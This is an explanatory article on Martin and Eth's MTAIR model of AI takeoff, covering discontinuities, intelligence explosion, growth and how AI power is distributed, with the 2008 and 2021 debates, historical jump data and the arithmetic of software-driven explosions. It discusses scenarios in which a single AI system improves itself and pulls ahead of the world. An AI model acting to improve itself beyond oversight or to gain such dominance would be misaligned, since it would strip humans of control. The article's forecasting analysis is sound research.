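# "Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities": the MTAIR project's model of AI takeoff

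## What the post models and whose disagreement it maps

AI takeoff is the transition from AI slightly below human ability to AI far above it. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have since disagreed about how such a transition would go. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they would take, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. The disagreement continues, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats takeoff speed as a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's conclusions in a debate.

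Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth published *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* in 2021 on the discussion forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum; a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum is dated 30 September. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often have different questions in mind. One may be thinking of a sudden jump in what AI can do, another of how fast the world economy grows afterwards. Martin and Eth split the topic into four questions and drew a diagram connecting each to the beliefs that affect its answer, so that two people who disagree about takeoff can look for the belief they disagree on.

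### A diagram built to take numbers

The post is the fourth of eight in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series from a project of the same name. Eth led the project with David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year. The project started from a diagram in Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), which shows the main disputed hypotheses about AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to do what its overseers intend) as boxes joined by arrows. Only three of the boxes covered takeoff: a jump in capability on the way to artificial general intelligence, a jump after it, and AI that improves itself. Cottier and Shah attribute a jump after general intelligence mainly to self-improvement. Martin and Eth separated those two ideas, and much of their model depends on the separation.

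MTAIR added hypotheses to the 2019 diagram and rebuilt it in Analytica, a program for visual decision models. Each node is one question or claim, and a module is a group of linked nodes that answers a larger question. The team planned to attach probabilities to the nodes and run Monte Carlo simulations, in which the software repeatedly draws a value for every uncertain input and counts how often each outcome results.

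An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. In Martin and Eth's example, an arrow runs from the date at which advanced AI arrives to the number of scientific breakthroughs still missing. An early date does not reduce the number of missing breakthroughs, but someone who learned that advanced AI was only a few years off would have good reason to think that few remained. The distinction matters when using the model for policy. A law that delayed advanced AI by ten years would not change the number of missing breakthroughs, so the arrow cannot be used to predict the law's effects.

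The software could accept expert probabilities before the team had collected any. Englander said in a forum comment that users could enter their own numbers and get updated results, but that the team had not done much of the quantitative work or begun formal elicitation (structured questioning of experts). *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post, describes a card-sorting exercise to show how experts group the field's concepts. The team had tried its methods internally but not yet on outside experts. A summary report by Clarke and colleagues, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial implementation that "can incorporate" probability estimates. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis on automating this kind of modelling, credits MTAIR with collecting estimates through structured expert interviews, which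 is hard to reconcile with the team's own account.

A later MTAIR model used expert estimates, but none of them were for the takeoff questions. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presents an Analytica version of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The model uses estimates that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had already given. The median reviewer's estimates implied a 9.15 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the reviewers differed so widely that Martin and colleagues modelled the spread as a separate uncertainty. The 2021 takeoff model shows which beliefs support which conclusions, and its users supply the probabilities.

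### What the model predicts

The model's central term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that, singly or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do, or can learn to do them quickly by human standards. Martin and Eth chose it over "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence" because many readers associate those terms with assumptions about what intelligence is. A large collection of specialised systems would qualify as HLMI if together they covered nearly all the work, so the definition does not require a single humanlike mind.

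Takeoff, in the model, has four outputs:

- Discontinuity: whether AI capability makes a very large and sudden jump, well above the earlier trend, either up to HLMI or onward from it. Jumps that come from AI improving itself do not count.
- Intelligence explosion: whether AI speeds up AI progress so much that progress becomes nearly vertical over a large range.
- Takeoff speed: how fast the world economy, or whatever replaces it, grows once HLMI is a mature technology.
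- Distribution: whether many comparably powerful AI systems exist, or only one or a few dominant ones.

The first two questions concern what AI can do, and the last two concern what happens to the world as a result. In the diagram, the answers about jumps and explosions feed into the answers about growth and distribution. An explosion could begin as soon as HLMI arrives or after a period of slower growth. The answer to one of the first two questions doesn't determine the answer to the other, since capability could jump once and then level off, or climb smoothly for years before it explodes.

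### Four beliefs about intelligence

Several parts of the wider MTAIR model feed these outputs, including modules on when and how HLMI arrives and on hardware overhang (when far more computing power is available than the first HLMI needs). The deepest disagreements are earlier in the model, in a module on analogies and general assumptions about intelligence, which a previous post in the series described. Later parts of the model use four answers from that module.

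One variable is the difficulty of marginal intelligence improvements at HLMI, meaning how hard it is to make a system of roughly human ability slightly more capable. Another is how quickly that difficulty rises beyond HLMI. The team counts a rise as "strongly increasing" if it is exponential or faster, so that each further step of the same size is harder than the one before by at least some fixed factor. The two variables are separate because improvement might be hard at the human level but get no harder afterwards, or start easy and soon become prohibitively hard.

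The third answer is that some limit might hold intelligence to a level not much above the human one, which would prevent an explosion. Physics might impose such a limit, but the team thought a conceptual objection was more likely to rule out an explosion. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised for its own body, surroundings and problems. On that view, "more intelligent in general" has little meaning, and tuning the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily capable.

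The fourth is whether progress in intelligence is limited mainly by intelligence itself or by something else. A smarter researcher may think of a better experiment and still have to wait for the result. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has pointed out that producing computer hardware involves designing chips, building factories and securing materials, which are very different tasks, some of them physical. The limit could also be digital. A brain emulation running a million times faster than a person would experience ordinary computers as a million times slower, and would spend much of its time waiting for calculations to finish.

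The last two answers draw heavily on general assumptions of this kind. For the two about difficulty, the team looked to five areas: human evolution, human cultural history, the history of AI, current machine learning and the human brain. If intelligence rose quickly among the ancestors of humans without a matching rise in selection for it, that is evidence that improving intelligence is easy. If selection for intelligence also rose sharply, the problem may have been harder, with the gains coming from much stronger selection. In machine learning, the economist Robin Hanson argued that sudden leaps should give a few breakthrough papers an unusually large share of citations, and that the field shows no such pattern.

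A reader of the analogies post objected that current machine learning is hard to use as evidence about takeoff speed. Someone who believes that one great undiscovered insight separates us from HLMI would see little sign of easy improvement in present systems and still expect a fast takeoff. The diagram leaves room for this view in its treatment of sudden jumps, but it is unclear whether "machine learning shows easy improvement" refers to today's algorithms or to the ones HLMI eventually uses.

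### From analogies to probabilities

The team combined these comparisons using a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method for judging between two hypotheses from several pieces of evidence. The hypotheses are that improvement is easy and that it is hard. For each claim from the five areas, the method requires the probability of the claim if improvement were easy and its probability if improvement were hard.

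Take the claim that the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, has the same basic architecture throughout. If it does, one simple algorithm may lie behind most human thought, and other simple algorithms may scale up well too. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that easy and hard each start at 50 per cent, and that a uniform neocortex has a probability of 60 per cent if improvement is easy and 30 per cent if it is hard. Should neuroscientists then establish that the neocortex is uniform, the calculation runs:

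P(easy | uniform) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67 per cent

If they establish the opposite, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.7 gives about 36 per cent. Someone only 70 per cent sure of uniformity can weight the two results 70 to 30 to get about 58 per cent.

The method separates two questions that people easily confuse: whether a claim is true, and whether it tells us anything about AI. In the example, complete certainty that the claim about the brain is true moves the estimate only from 50 to 67 per cent, because the claim is weak evidence about machines. If the claim were equally likely under both hypotheses, the estimate would not change. The team adopted the classifier because specialists can often settle a question about evolution or neuroscience while its relevance to HLMI remains disputed.

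The word "naive" refers to the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true, which is doubtful here. Suppose we add the claim that the human genome is too small to describe a complicated brain, and give it the same two-to-one ratio in favour of easy improvement. The odds become four to one, a probability of 80 per cent. But a small genome and a uniform neocortex may both reflect the same fact, that the brain repeats a simple design. If the genome claim adds nothing new, the estimate should stay at 67 per cent. Many of the analogies overlap in this way, so a user who enters them all at face value will probably be too confident.

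### The 2008 debate and the four positions

The dispute behind the diagram predates the software. In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI system could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a fairly simple design, once somebody found it, would learn many skills and then get better at improving itself. He cited the scientific method as a precedent, since that one insight about how to think gave humans far greater control over nature.

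Hanson expected capable AI to be a huge accumulation of separate innovations, which many organisations would build up and trade with one another, much as an economy accumulates tools and know-how. On this view, a good architecture would be useless without a great deal of good content. Hanson saw the issue as how much each architectural insight adds and how quickly anyone can find the next one. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and Hanson thought even this was nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world.

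GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could write a small working app from a short description although nobody had programmed it to write apps, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. The evidence from language models does favour Yudkowsky over Hanson on whether a simple architecture fed with data can acquire many skills. It is much weaker evidence on whether one project would pull ahead, because a simple recipe may also be easy for rivals to copy. Yudkowsky has also conceded that deep learning scaled and generalised faster and earlier than in the picture he defended against Hanson.

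Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a third position in a 2018 essay. He expected AI to transform the economy continuously but at an accelerating rate, with weaker systems changing the world before the strongest arrived. Martin and Eth present the three views alongside that of an unnamed sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI progress explode? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
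| Does capability jump without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast does the economy grow? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings on the way that take about a year | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
| Do many comparable systems share the lead? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries are Martin and Eth's 2021 interpretation of these three people's public statements. The three did not fill in a questionnaire, and their views may have changed since.

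Christiano's column shows why a single scale from slow to fast is not enough. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be an intelligence explosion, but agrees with Hanson that there will be no jump and that AI will be spread among many projects. His column also shows why the model needs separate inputs for how hard improvement is at the human level and how steeply that difficulty rises afterwards. The MTAIR team took Christiano's doubts about a few key insights falling into place to mean that improvement is hard at the human level. Someone who believes this and still expects an explosion has to think that the difficulty does not rise too steeply afterwards.

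Hanson and the sceptic, by contrast, give identical answers to every yes-or-no question and differ only on growth. That difference is enormous, since an economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. The sceptic's column covers a narrower group than its label suggests, because the growth question assumes that HLMI has arrived and matured. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, includes people who doubt that HLMI will arrive, because general intelligence may need major breakthroughs beyond deep learning. MTAIR handles that doubt in a separate module. One speaker in the study is closer to the sceptic in the table, and argued, much as Chollet had, that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment acting together, so a self-improving AI would meet exponentially growing friction.

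## Whether AI capability would jump suddenly

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses "discontinuity" to mean a sudden jump in AI capability above the earlier trend that does not come from AI improving itself. A very steep rise counts, even if the curve is mathematically continuous.

Progress can be extremely fast and still be continuous. In an earlier essay, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), Martin gave the example of world output over the past 10,000 years. On a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution looks like a sudden jump, but Martin counted the growth as continuous because the whole series roughly fits one hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The distinction matters because some proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on less advanced systems to supervise more advanced ones. Martin thought this could work even in a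 very fast takeoff if the steps between systems stayed small, but would probably fail across a large jump.

Martin's 2020 essay used "discontinuity" more broadly than the 2021 model does. Suppose AI below some threshold makes a few improvements to itself and then stops, while AI just above it keeps improving. Crossing that threshold would be a discontinuity in the essay's sense, in the rate of progress if not in capability. In the model, it would count as an intelligence explosion without a discontinuity.

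### Guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons

Most technologies combine many small innovations, and they usually still work without a few of them, though somewhat less well. Guns developed this way. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower and much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed. Progress sped up greatly during the Industrial Revolution, but Martin finds no point at which guns suddenly became much better than earlier ones.

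Aircraft arrived suddenly. The Wright brothers made several breakthroughs within a few years, including a light enough engine and a way of controlling the plane, in a field where very few people were working. There are also few useful stages between not flying and flying, though Martin attributed most of the suddenness to the lack of earlier effort. Nuclear weapons were different because a fission bomb doesn't work until a whole set of breakthroughs is in place. Progress could therefore jump even if a country devoted a large share of the world's research effort to building one.

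Martin thought that AI would not repeat the history of aircraft, because slightly worse versions of a transformative AI would be worth a lot of money and somebody would probably build and sell them first. On this reasoning, anyone who expects a jump needs a reason to think that AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

### How the module produces a jump

In the model, AI capability can jump to HLMI, beyond it, or both. A jump to HLMI depends on whether hardware or software is the last requirement to be met.

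Suppose that the software is ready and developers are waiting for enough computing power. In the model, whether capability then jumps depends on whether AI with somewhat less computing power would be almost as capable as HLMI. If so, capability rises gradually as hardware is added. A jump requires capability to break from its earlier relationship with computing power shortly before HLMI. Martin and Eth suspected that whether this happens depends on the type of HLMI, and simply gave each type a fixed probability. They acknowledged that this node needs much more detail about when such a break would happen.

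If software is the bottleneck, AI capability might jump when the last idea is found, much as a machine starts working when its missing gear is fitted. Martin and Eth give the example of whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain. A project that is 99 per cent complete presumably has far less than 99 per cent of the abilities of a finished emulation.

Where there is no missing gear, the model uses the number of fundamental breakthroughs that remain. It treats them as roughly equal in size, so if two are left, the last one covers half the remaining distance, and if fifty are left, it covers 2 per cent. Martin and Eth had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough, but they sketched three bands by comparison with past advances in AI. They counted about three major paradigms so far (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many medium-sized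 advances, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models.

| Breakthroughs remaining | Major paradigms | Smaller breakthroughs | Large jump to HLMI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 | No |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 | No |

Several other answers in the model affect the choice of band. More breakthroughs probably remain if improving AI is difficult at the human level, or if environments that select for general intelligence are rare, a possibility the team calls the hard paths hypothesis. Expert opinion could also inform the choice, but the count depends heavily on what qualifies as one breakthrough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has named four missing breakthroughs, including cumulative learning and the ability of a system to manage its own mental activity. Martin and Eth thought that each might correspond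 to a whole series of breakthroughs on their scale.

The "few" band is flawed because it explicitly includes zero breakthroughs, the case in which current deep learning reaches HLMI with minor algorithmic improvements and somewhat more computing power. Few breakthroughs suggest a jump because the last one would account for much of the progress, but with zero there is no last breakthrough. This doesn't matter if hardware is the bottleneck, because the model then doesn't use the number of breakthroughs. But if small software refinements come last, the model predicts a jump where progress should be unusually smooth. Giving zero its own band would fix this.

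A related problem is that the count falls as AI advances. Suppose HLMI was forty equal steps away in 2021 and researchers have since taken thirty-five of them. A user filling in the model now would choose "few" and get a large jump, although the final step is as small as it was in 2021. The number of steps left doesn't measure the distance they cover. An early date for HLMI also points the model towards "few", so it raises the probability of a jump in the same way, even when steady progress has brought HLMI close.

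Once HLMI exists, capability could jump further if the first system far exceeds the human level, or if it can spread across a large amount of spare computing power. Martin and Eth's closing notes add that this hardware overhang can enlarge a jump that has some other cause, but is not enough to produce one by itself. If AI approaches the human level gradually, slightly weaker systems take up the spare hardware along the way. But if AI leaps to HLMI from far below, the new system can suddenly use hardware that earlier systems could not use nearly as well, which makes the leap much larger.

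AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, reasons the same way about copying. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the example of a new audio player. People can copy it onto many machines at once, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

### One scale for intelligence and usefulness

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on what one measures. Martin and Eth put intelligence, capability and economic usefulness on a single scale, and they give an example of how this can mislead. Developers give a future language model ten times as much computing power, and its accuracy on a language test rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Its errors have fallen tenfold, in line with the trend, so its test performance hasn't jumped. But its usefulness would have increased enormously if the smaller model could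 plan only a day ahead and do little more than write news articles, while the larger one could plan a year ahead and run companies and governments.

In such a case, Martin and Eth would want "capability" to mean economic usefulness, but the evidence on how AI improves with computing power comes from test scores, such as accuracy at predicting the next word. They conceded that evidence about usefulness might not appear until HLMI is much closer.

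AI Impacts expects measures of value to change more smoothly than technical measures. If a gun firing slightly faster than 500 metres per second were a hundred times as useful as one firing slightly slower, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so speed would jump but value for money would barely change. This argument works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. The developers in the language-model example cannot test beforehand whether their next system will be able to run a company, so they would not have spent in proportion to the gain.

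### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) measured the size of past jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

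The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress, and fifteen contained one worth more than a hundred. Some of the data were patchy, so the researchers also judged whether each jump lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced jumps of over a century that met this standard:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
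- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, which count separately
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones

Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was error rates in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet famously won in 2012, though the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

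AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and about a third of those had a clear jump equal to over a century of progress. These figures therefore can't be read as the odds that a typical technology will jump, and AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound.

The results also depend on which curve the researchers extend. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Relative to a steady exponential trend, it arrived about 400 years early. But the size of Royal Navy warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola. Relative to that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early, and the jumps in the navy's own ships disappear. A hyperbola that removes a jump in hindsight can still be a bad forecast. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that this one implied ships of unlimited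 size by the late 1860s. On many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

Grace also explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes became faster for sixteen years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so their speed had no effect on the record for crossing it. When their range reached the required distance of about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled at once. AI could follow a similar course if its skill rose steadily but employers could use little of it until systems became reliable enough to work alone. Such jumps are partly predictable. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have foreseen the jump that intercontinental missiles would bring.

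### The argument from human evolution

AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument it had seen that artificial general intelligence was more likely than other technologies to jump suddenly in capability, though it called the question open. It reached this view in about 2018, when it had verified only around five historical jumps and thought the base rate was extremely low. Two years later, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, so the starting probability of a jump in AI should be somewhat higher, even if the arguments about AI in particular are no stronger.

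Yudkowsky's main reason for treating AI as an exception comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, by his figure, yet only humans build spacecraft. In 2008 he took this to suggest that general intelligence is like a machine "that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

Christiano replied that natural selection had hardly favoured chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so a few simple changes might greatly improve those abilities. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak. Martin's essay accepts this reply and compares human intelligence to aircraft, since little effort went into either until a late burst. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and to sharing innovations, rather than to far greater individual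 intelligence.

Yudkowsky still held that, whatever natural selection had favoured, a fairly small change to an ape's brain had opened up a huge range of new tasks at once. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear reactors. This is good evidence that such a change is possible, but weaker evidence that AI developers will come across one suddenly, because that depends on how thoroughly they have already explored similar designs.

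### The 2021 dialogues

On 22 November, nearly two months after Martin and Eth's post, MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the first of a series of written debates between him and Christiano. Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful AI would have slightly worse predecessors, but denied that they would have nearly as much effect on the world. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the power. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

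Christiano argued that heavy investment makes sudden jumps less likely. A single project can improve suddenly when it adopts an idea that others already use, but the best system in a crowded field rarely does, because competitors have already made the easy improvements. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, played Go at a level about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed jumps like this largely to a big laboratory entering a field that had previously attracted little investment. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it could transform the world. Yudkowsky thought that the decisive system could still come from an obscure part of the field that had received little investment.

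The discontinuity module has no node for this disagreement. Martin's 2020 essay gave low effort as one of its two explanations for sudden progress, but every input to the 2021 module concerns the technology or when it arrives. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on how many breakthroughs remain and still disagree about whether capability would jump, because Christiano expects well-funded rivals to build something almost as good first.

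In a later exchange in the series, Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger debated whether the history of other technologies is relevant at all. Shah, who co-wrote the 2019 diagram on which MTAIR built, started from a probability of roughly 5 per cent that AI capability would jump suddenly, on the assumption that about one technology in twenty jumps as nuclear weapons did. He saw nothing about AI that justified changing that number much. Bensinger, of MIRI, thought this was the wrong starting point. In his view, the closest precedent for a machine with general intelligence is the human species, which did take over the world, and the record of ships and bridges has very little relevance.

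Christiano and Yudkowsky, the two main debaters, struggled to find predictions they disagreed on. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result was not much evidence of a jump. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), both systems solved the same five of the six problems, and those five were no harder than problems that AI could already solve.

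### What the measured trends show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, also maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four for each model, so that a single saturated test does not distort a model's score. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warned that its estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. Progress on that measure sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

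In 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the finding further with four measures, including the index, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics score. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that three of the four showed acceleration.

None of this is close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' method. At the old rate of 8 points a year, a jump of ten years' progress would require one model to score about 80 points above the trend. Between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the top score on Epoch's index rose by about 17 points. That is a little over two years of progress at the old rate, made in fourteen months and spread over several releases. From the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) onwards, progress followed a new straight line, with the best models gaining 14 points a year.

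The method sets a high bar for AI, because the faster a field is already moving, the larger a leap must be to count as ten years of progress. But the sizes of the steps support the same conclusion. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals at its launch in 2023 and led the index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, as The Decoder reported from Epoch's data, and each model typically led for about seven weeks. The steps became smaller and more frequent. Christiano's account of a crowded, well-funded industry predicts this pattern. Yudkowsky's account also allows for it, since a missing gear would not affect benchmark scores until somebody supplied it.

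Epoch links the 2024 change of pace to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Later accelerations may instead come from AI speeding up AI research. According to Globaia, METR assessed in November 2026 how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and judged the risk of even faster acceleration to be significant. If AI's own research causes the next change of pace, that change will fall under the question of an intelligence explosion, however sudden it is.

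## Whether AI improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion

Once HLMI exists, it can do AI research, and the better AI that results can do better research. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* has a separate module on whether this loop would lead to an intelligence explosion. It might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

The module draws partly on Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats the question as one about returns on investment: how much an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and whether it can reinvest that gain equally well. Yudkowsky suggested that each side of the debate write down the returns it expects as a curve, so that people could check the curves against history. His own evidence came partly from human evolution, whose relevance to AI is disputed.

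Martin and Eth add a simpler argument. HLMI can invent things, so it should speed up technological progress in general. Unless AI is a special case, HLMI should speed up its own development too. The module's conditions cover the ways AI might be a special case.

### The routes to an explosion

On the software route, HLMI finds better ways to build and train AI. The model predicts an intelligence explosion if three conditions, settled earlier in the model, all hold: the difficulty of improving intelligence does not rise exponentially or faster, intelligence has no upper limit barely above the human level, and progress is limited mainly by intelligence rather than by a physical process that nobody can speed up.

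Martin and Eth thought the last condition needed more detail, because there are many candidates for such a process and people disagree about them.

On the hardware route, HLMI designs better chips, the chips run more copies of HLMI, and the copies do more chip research. The combined capability of all AI could then explode even if no single system became more capable on a fixed amount of hardware. This can happen only if hardware progress increases with the number of researchers, the difficulty of further progress doesn't rise too steeply, and hardware still has plenty of room to improve.

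*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts an early version of this idea from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Using the faster computers, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total. In practice, each doubling has taken more and more people and money, and new chips take time to manufacture however fast the designers think.

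Martin and Eth acknowledged that they had left out the possibility that better software and better hardware might each speed up research on the other, and together cause an explosion that neither could cause alone.

The module outputs whether an intelligence explosion eventually happens, which could be long after HLMI. The first HLMI might be of a type that cannot improve itself explosively, but if another type could, the model assumes that somebody will eventually build it. The module does not cover explosions that begin before HLMI. One could begin that early because AI that had taken over AI research might still be unable to do much of the other work that people do.

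### Chollet's objection

Besides doubting that intelligence is general, Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that outside bottlenecks would stop any loop of AI improving AI, because when one part of a system improves itself, other parts start to hold it back. He pointed out that self-reinforcing loops are common. A military empire can use its strength to conquer territory and become stronger, and an investor can reinvest profits. In his view, such systems tend to grow linearly or level off. His closest comparison to self-improving AI was science, and he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. He also wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

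Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by imagining AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster in a virtual world, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. They would lose much of that speed waiting for their programs to run, but he still expected progress to be perhaps fifty times as fast. He added that people deliberately work around bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially.

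The thought experiment is a good answer to the claim that brains are not a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that there would be an explosion. Progress could become fifty times as fast and then stay at that rate. World output is also weak evidence, since growth at a steady percentage is not an explosion. For an explosion, progress has to keep speeding up as AI improves, so AI researchers must get better faster than the research gets harder.

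### When progress speeds up

Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought later put numbers on this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI that can do all the work of AI research, and examine whether software improvements alone could produce an explosion if the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed.

Whether AI improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion depends on a quantity called r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality doubles if the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, or if the researchers become more capable by an amount that helps research as much as doubling their number would. Cumulative effort includes all the research anyone has done so far.

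If S is software quality and E is cumulative effort, S is proportional to E^r. Doubling S therefore requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), and each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But when AI does the research, each doubling of S also doubles the amount of research done per month. So:

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

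This ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 1. The table shows three cases, and its last column gives the results if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 months (about 85 years) |

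At r = 2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about three and a half months. Eth and Davidson don't expect this, because r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware can run. They see no good reason to think this limit is only slightly above the first AI able to automate AI research.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling again takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in slightly under a year. They thought this roughly matched the yearly gains of the leading AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

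### The rule about rising difficulty

This arithmetic exposes a problem with the 2021 post's rule that exponentially rising difficulty prevents an explosion. The following calculation comes from neither work. Suppose we count intelligence in doublings of software quality. At r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before. Difficulty is rising exponentially, so the rule predicts no explosion. But progress explodes, because research capacity doubles at each step while the effort required grows by only 41 per cent.

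The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, by allowing for an explosion where none would happen. Suppose we measure intelligence in equal units of software quality, and r is 0.5. The effort needed for each extra unit then rises in proportion to quality. That is much slower than an exponential rise, so the rule allows for an explosion. But research capacity also rises in proportion to quality, so software gains the same number of units every month.

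The rule therefore depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess to illustrate the same problem with real measurements. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A rule that worked on any scale would compare how much harder the next step is with how much more research AI can do after taking it.

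The same method shows why the missing combined route matters. Suppose r is 0.7 for both software and hardware. If only one of them improves, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows. If both improve together, doubling each of them takes 2.7 times as much effort as in the previous round but quadruples the number of AI researchers. Each round then takes about a third less time than the last, and progress explodes. These numbers leave out the time needed to build chip factories, which could easily be the main constraint.

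### The evidence for r

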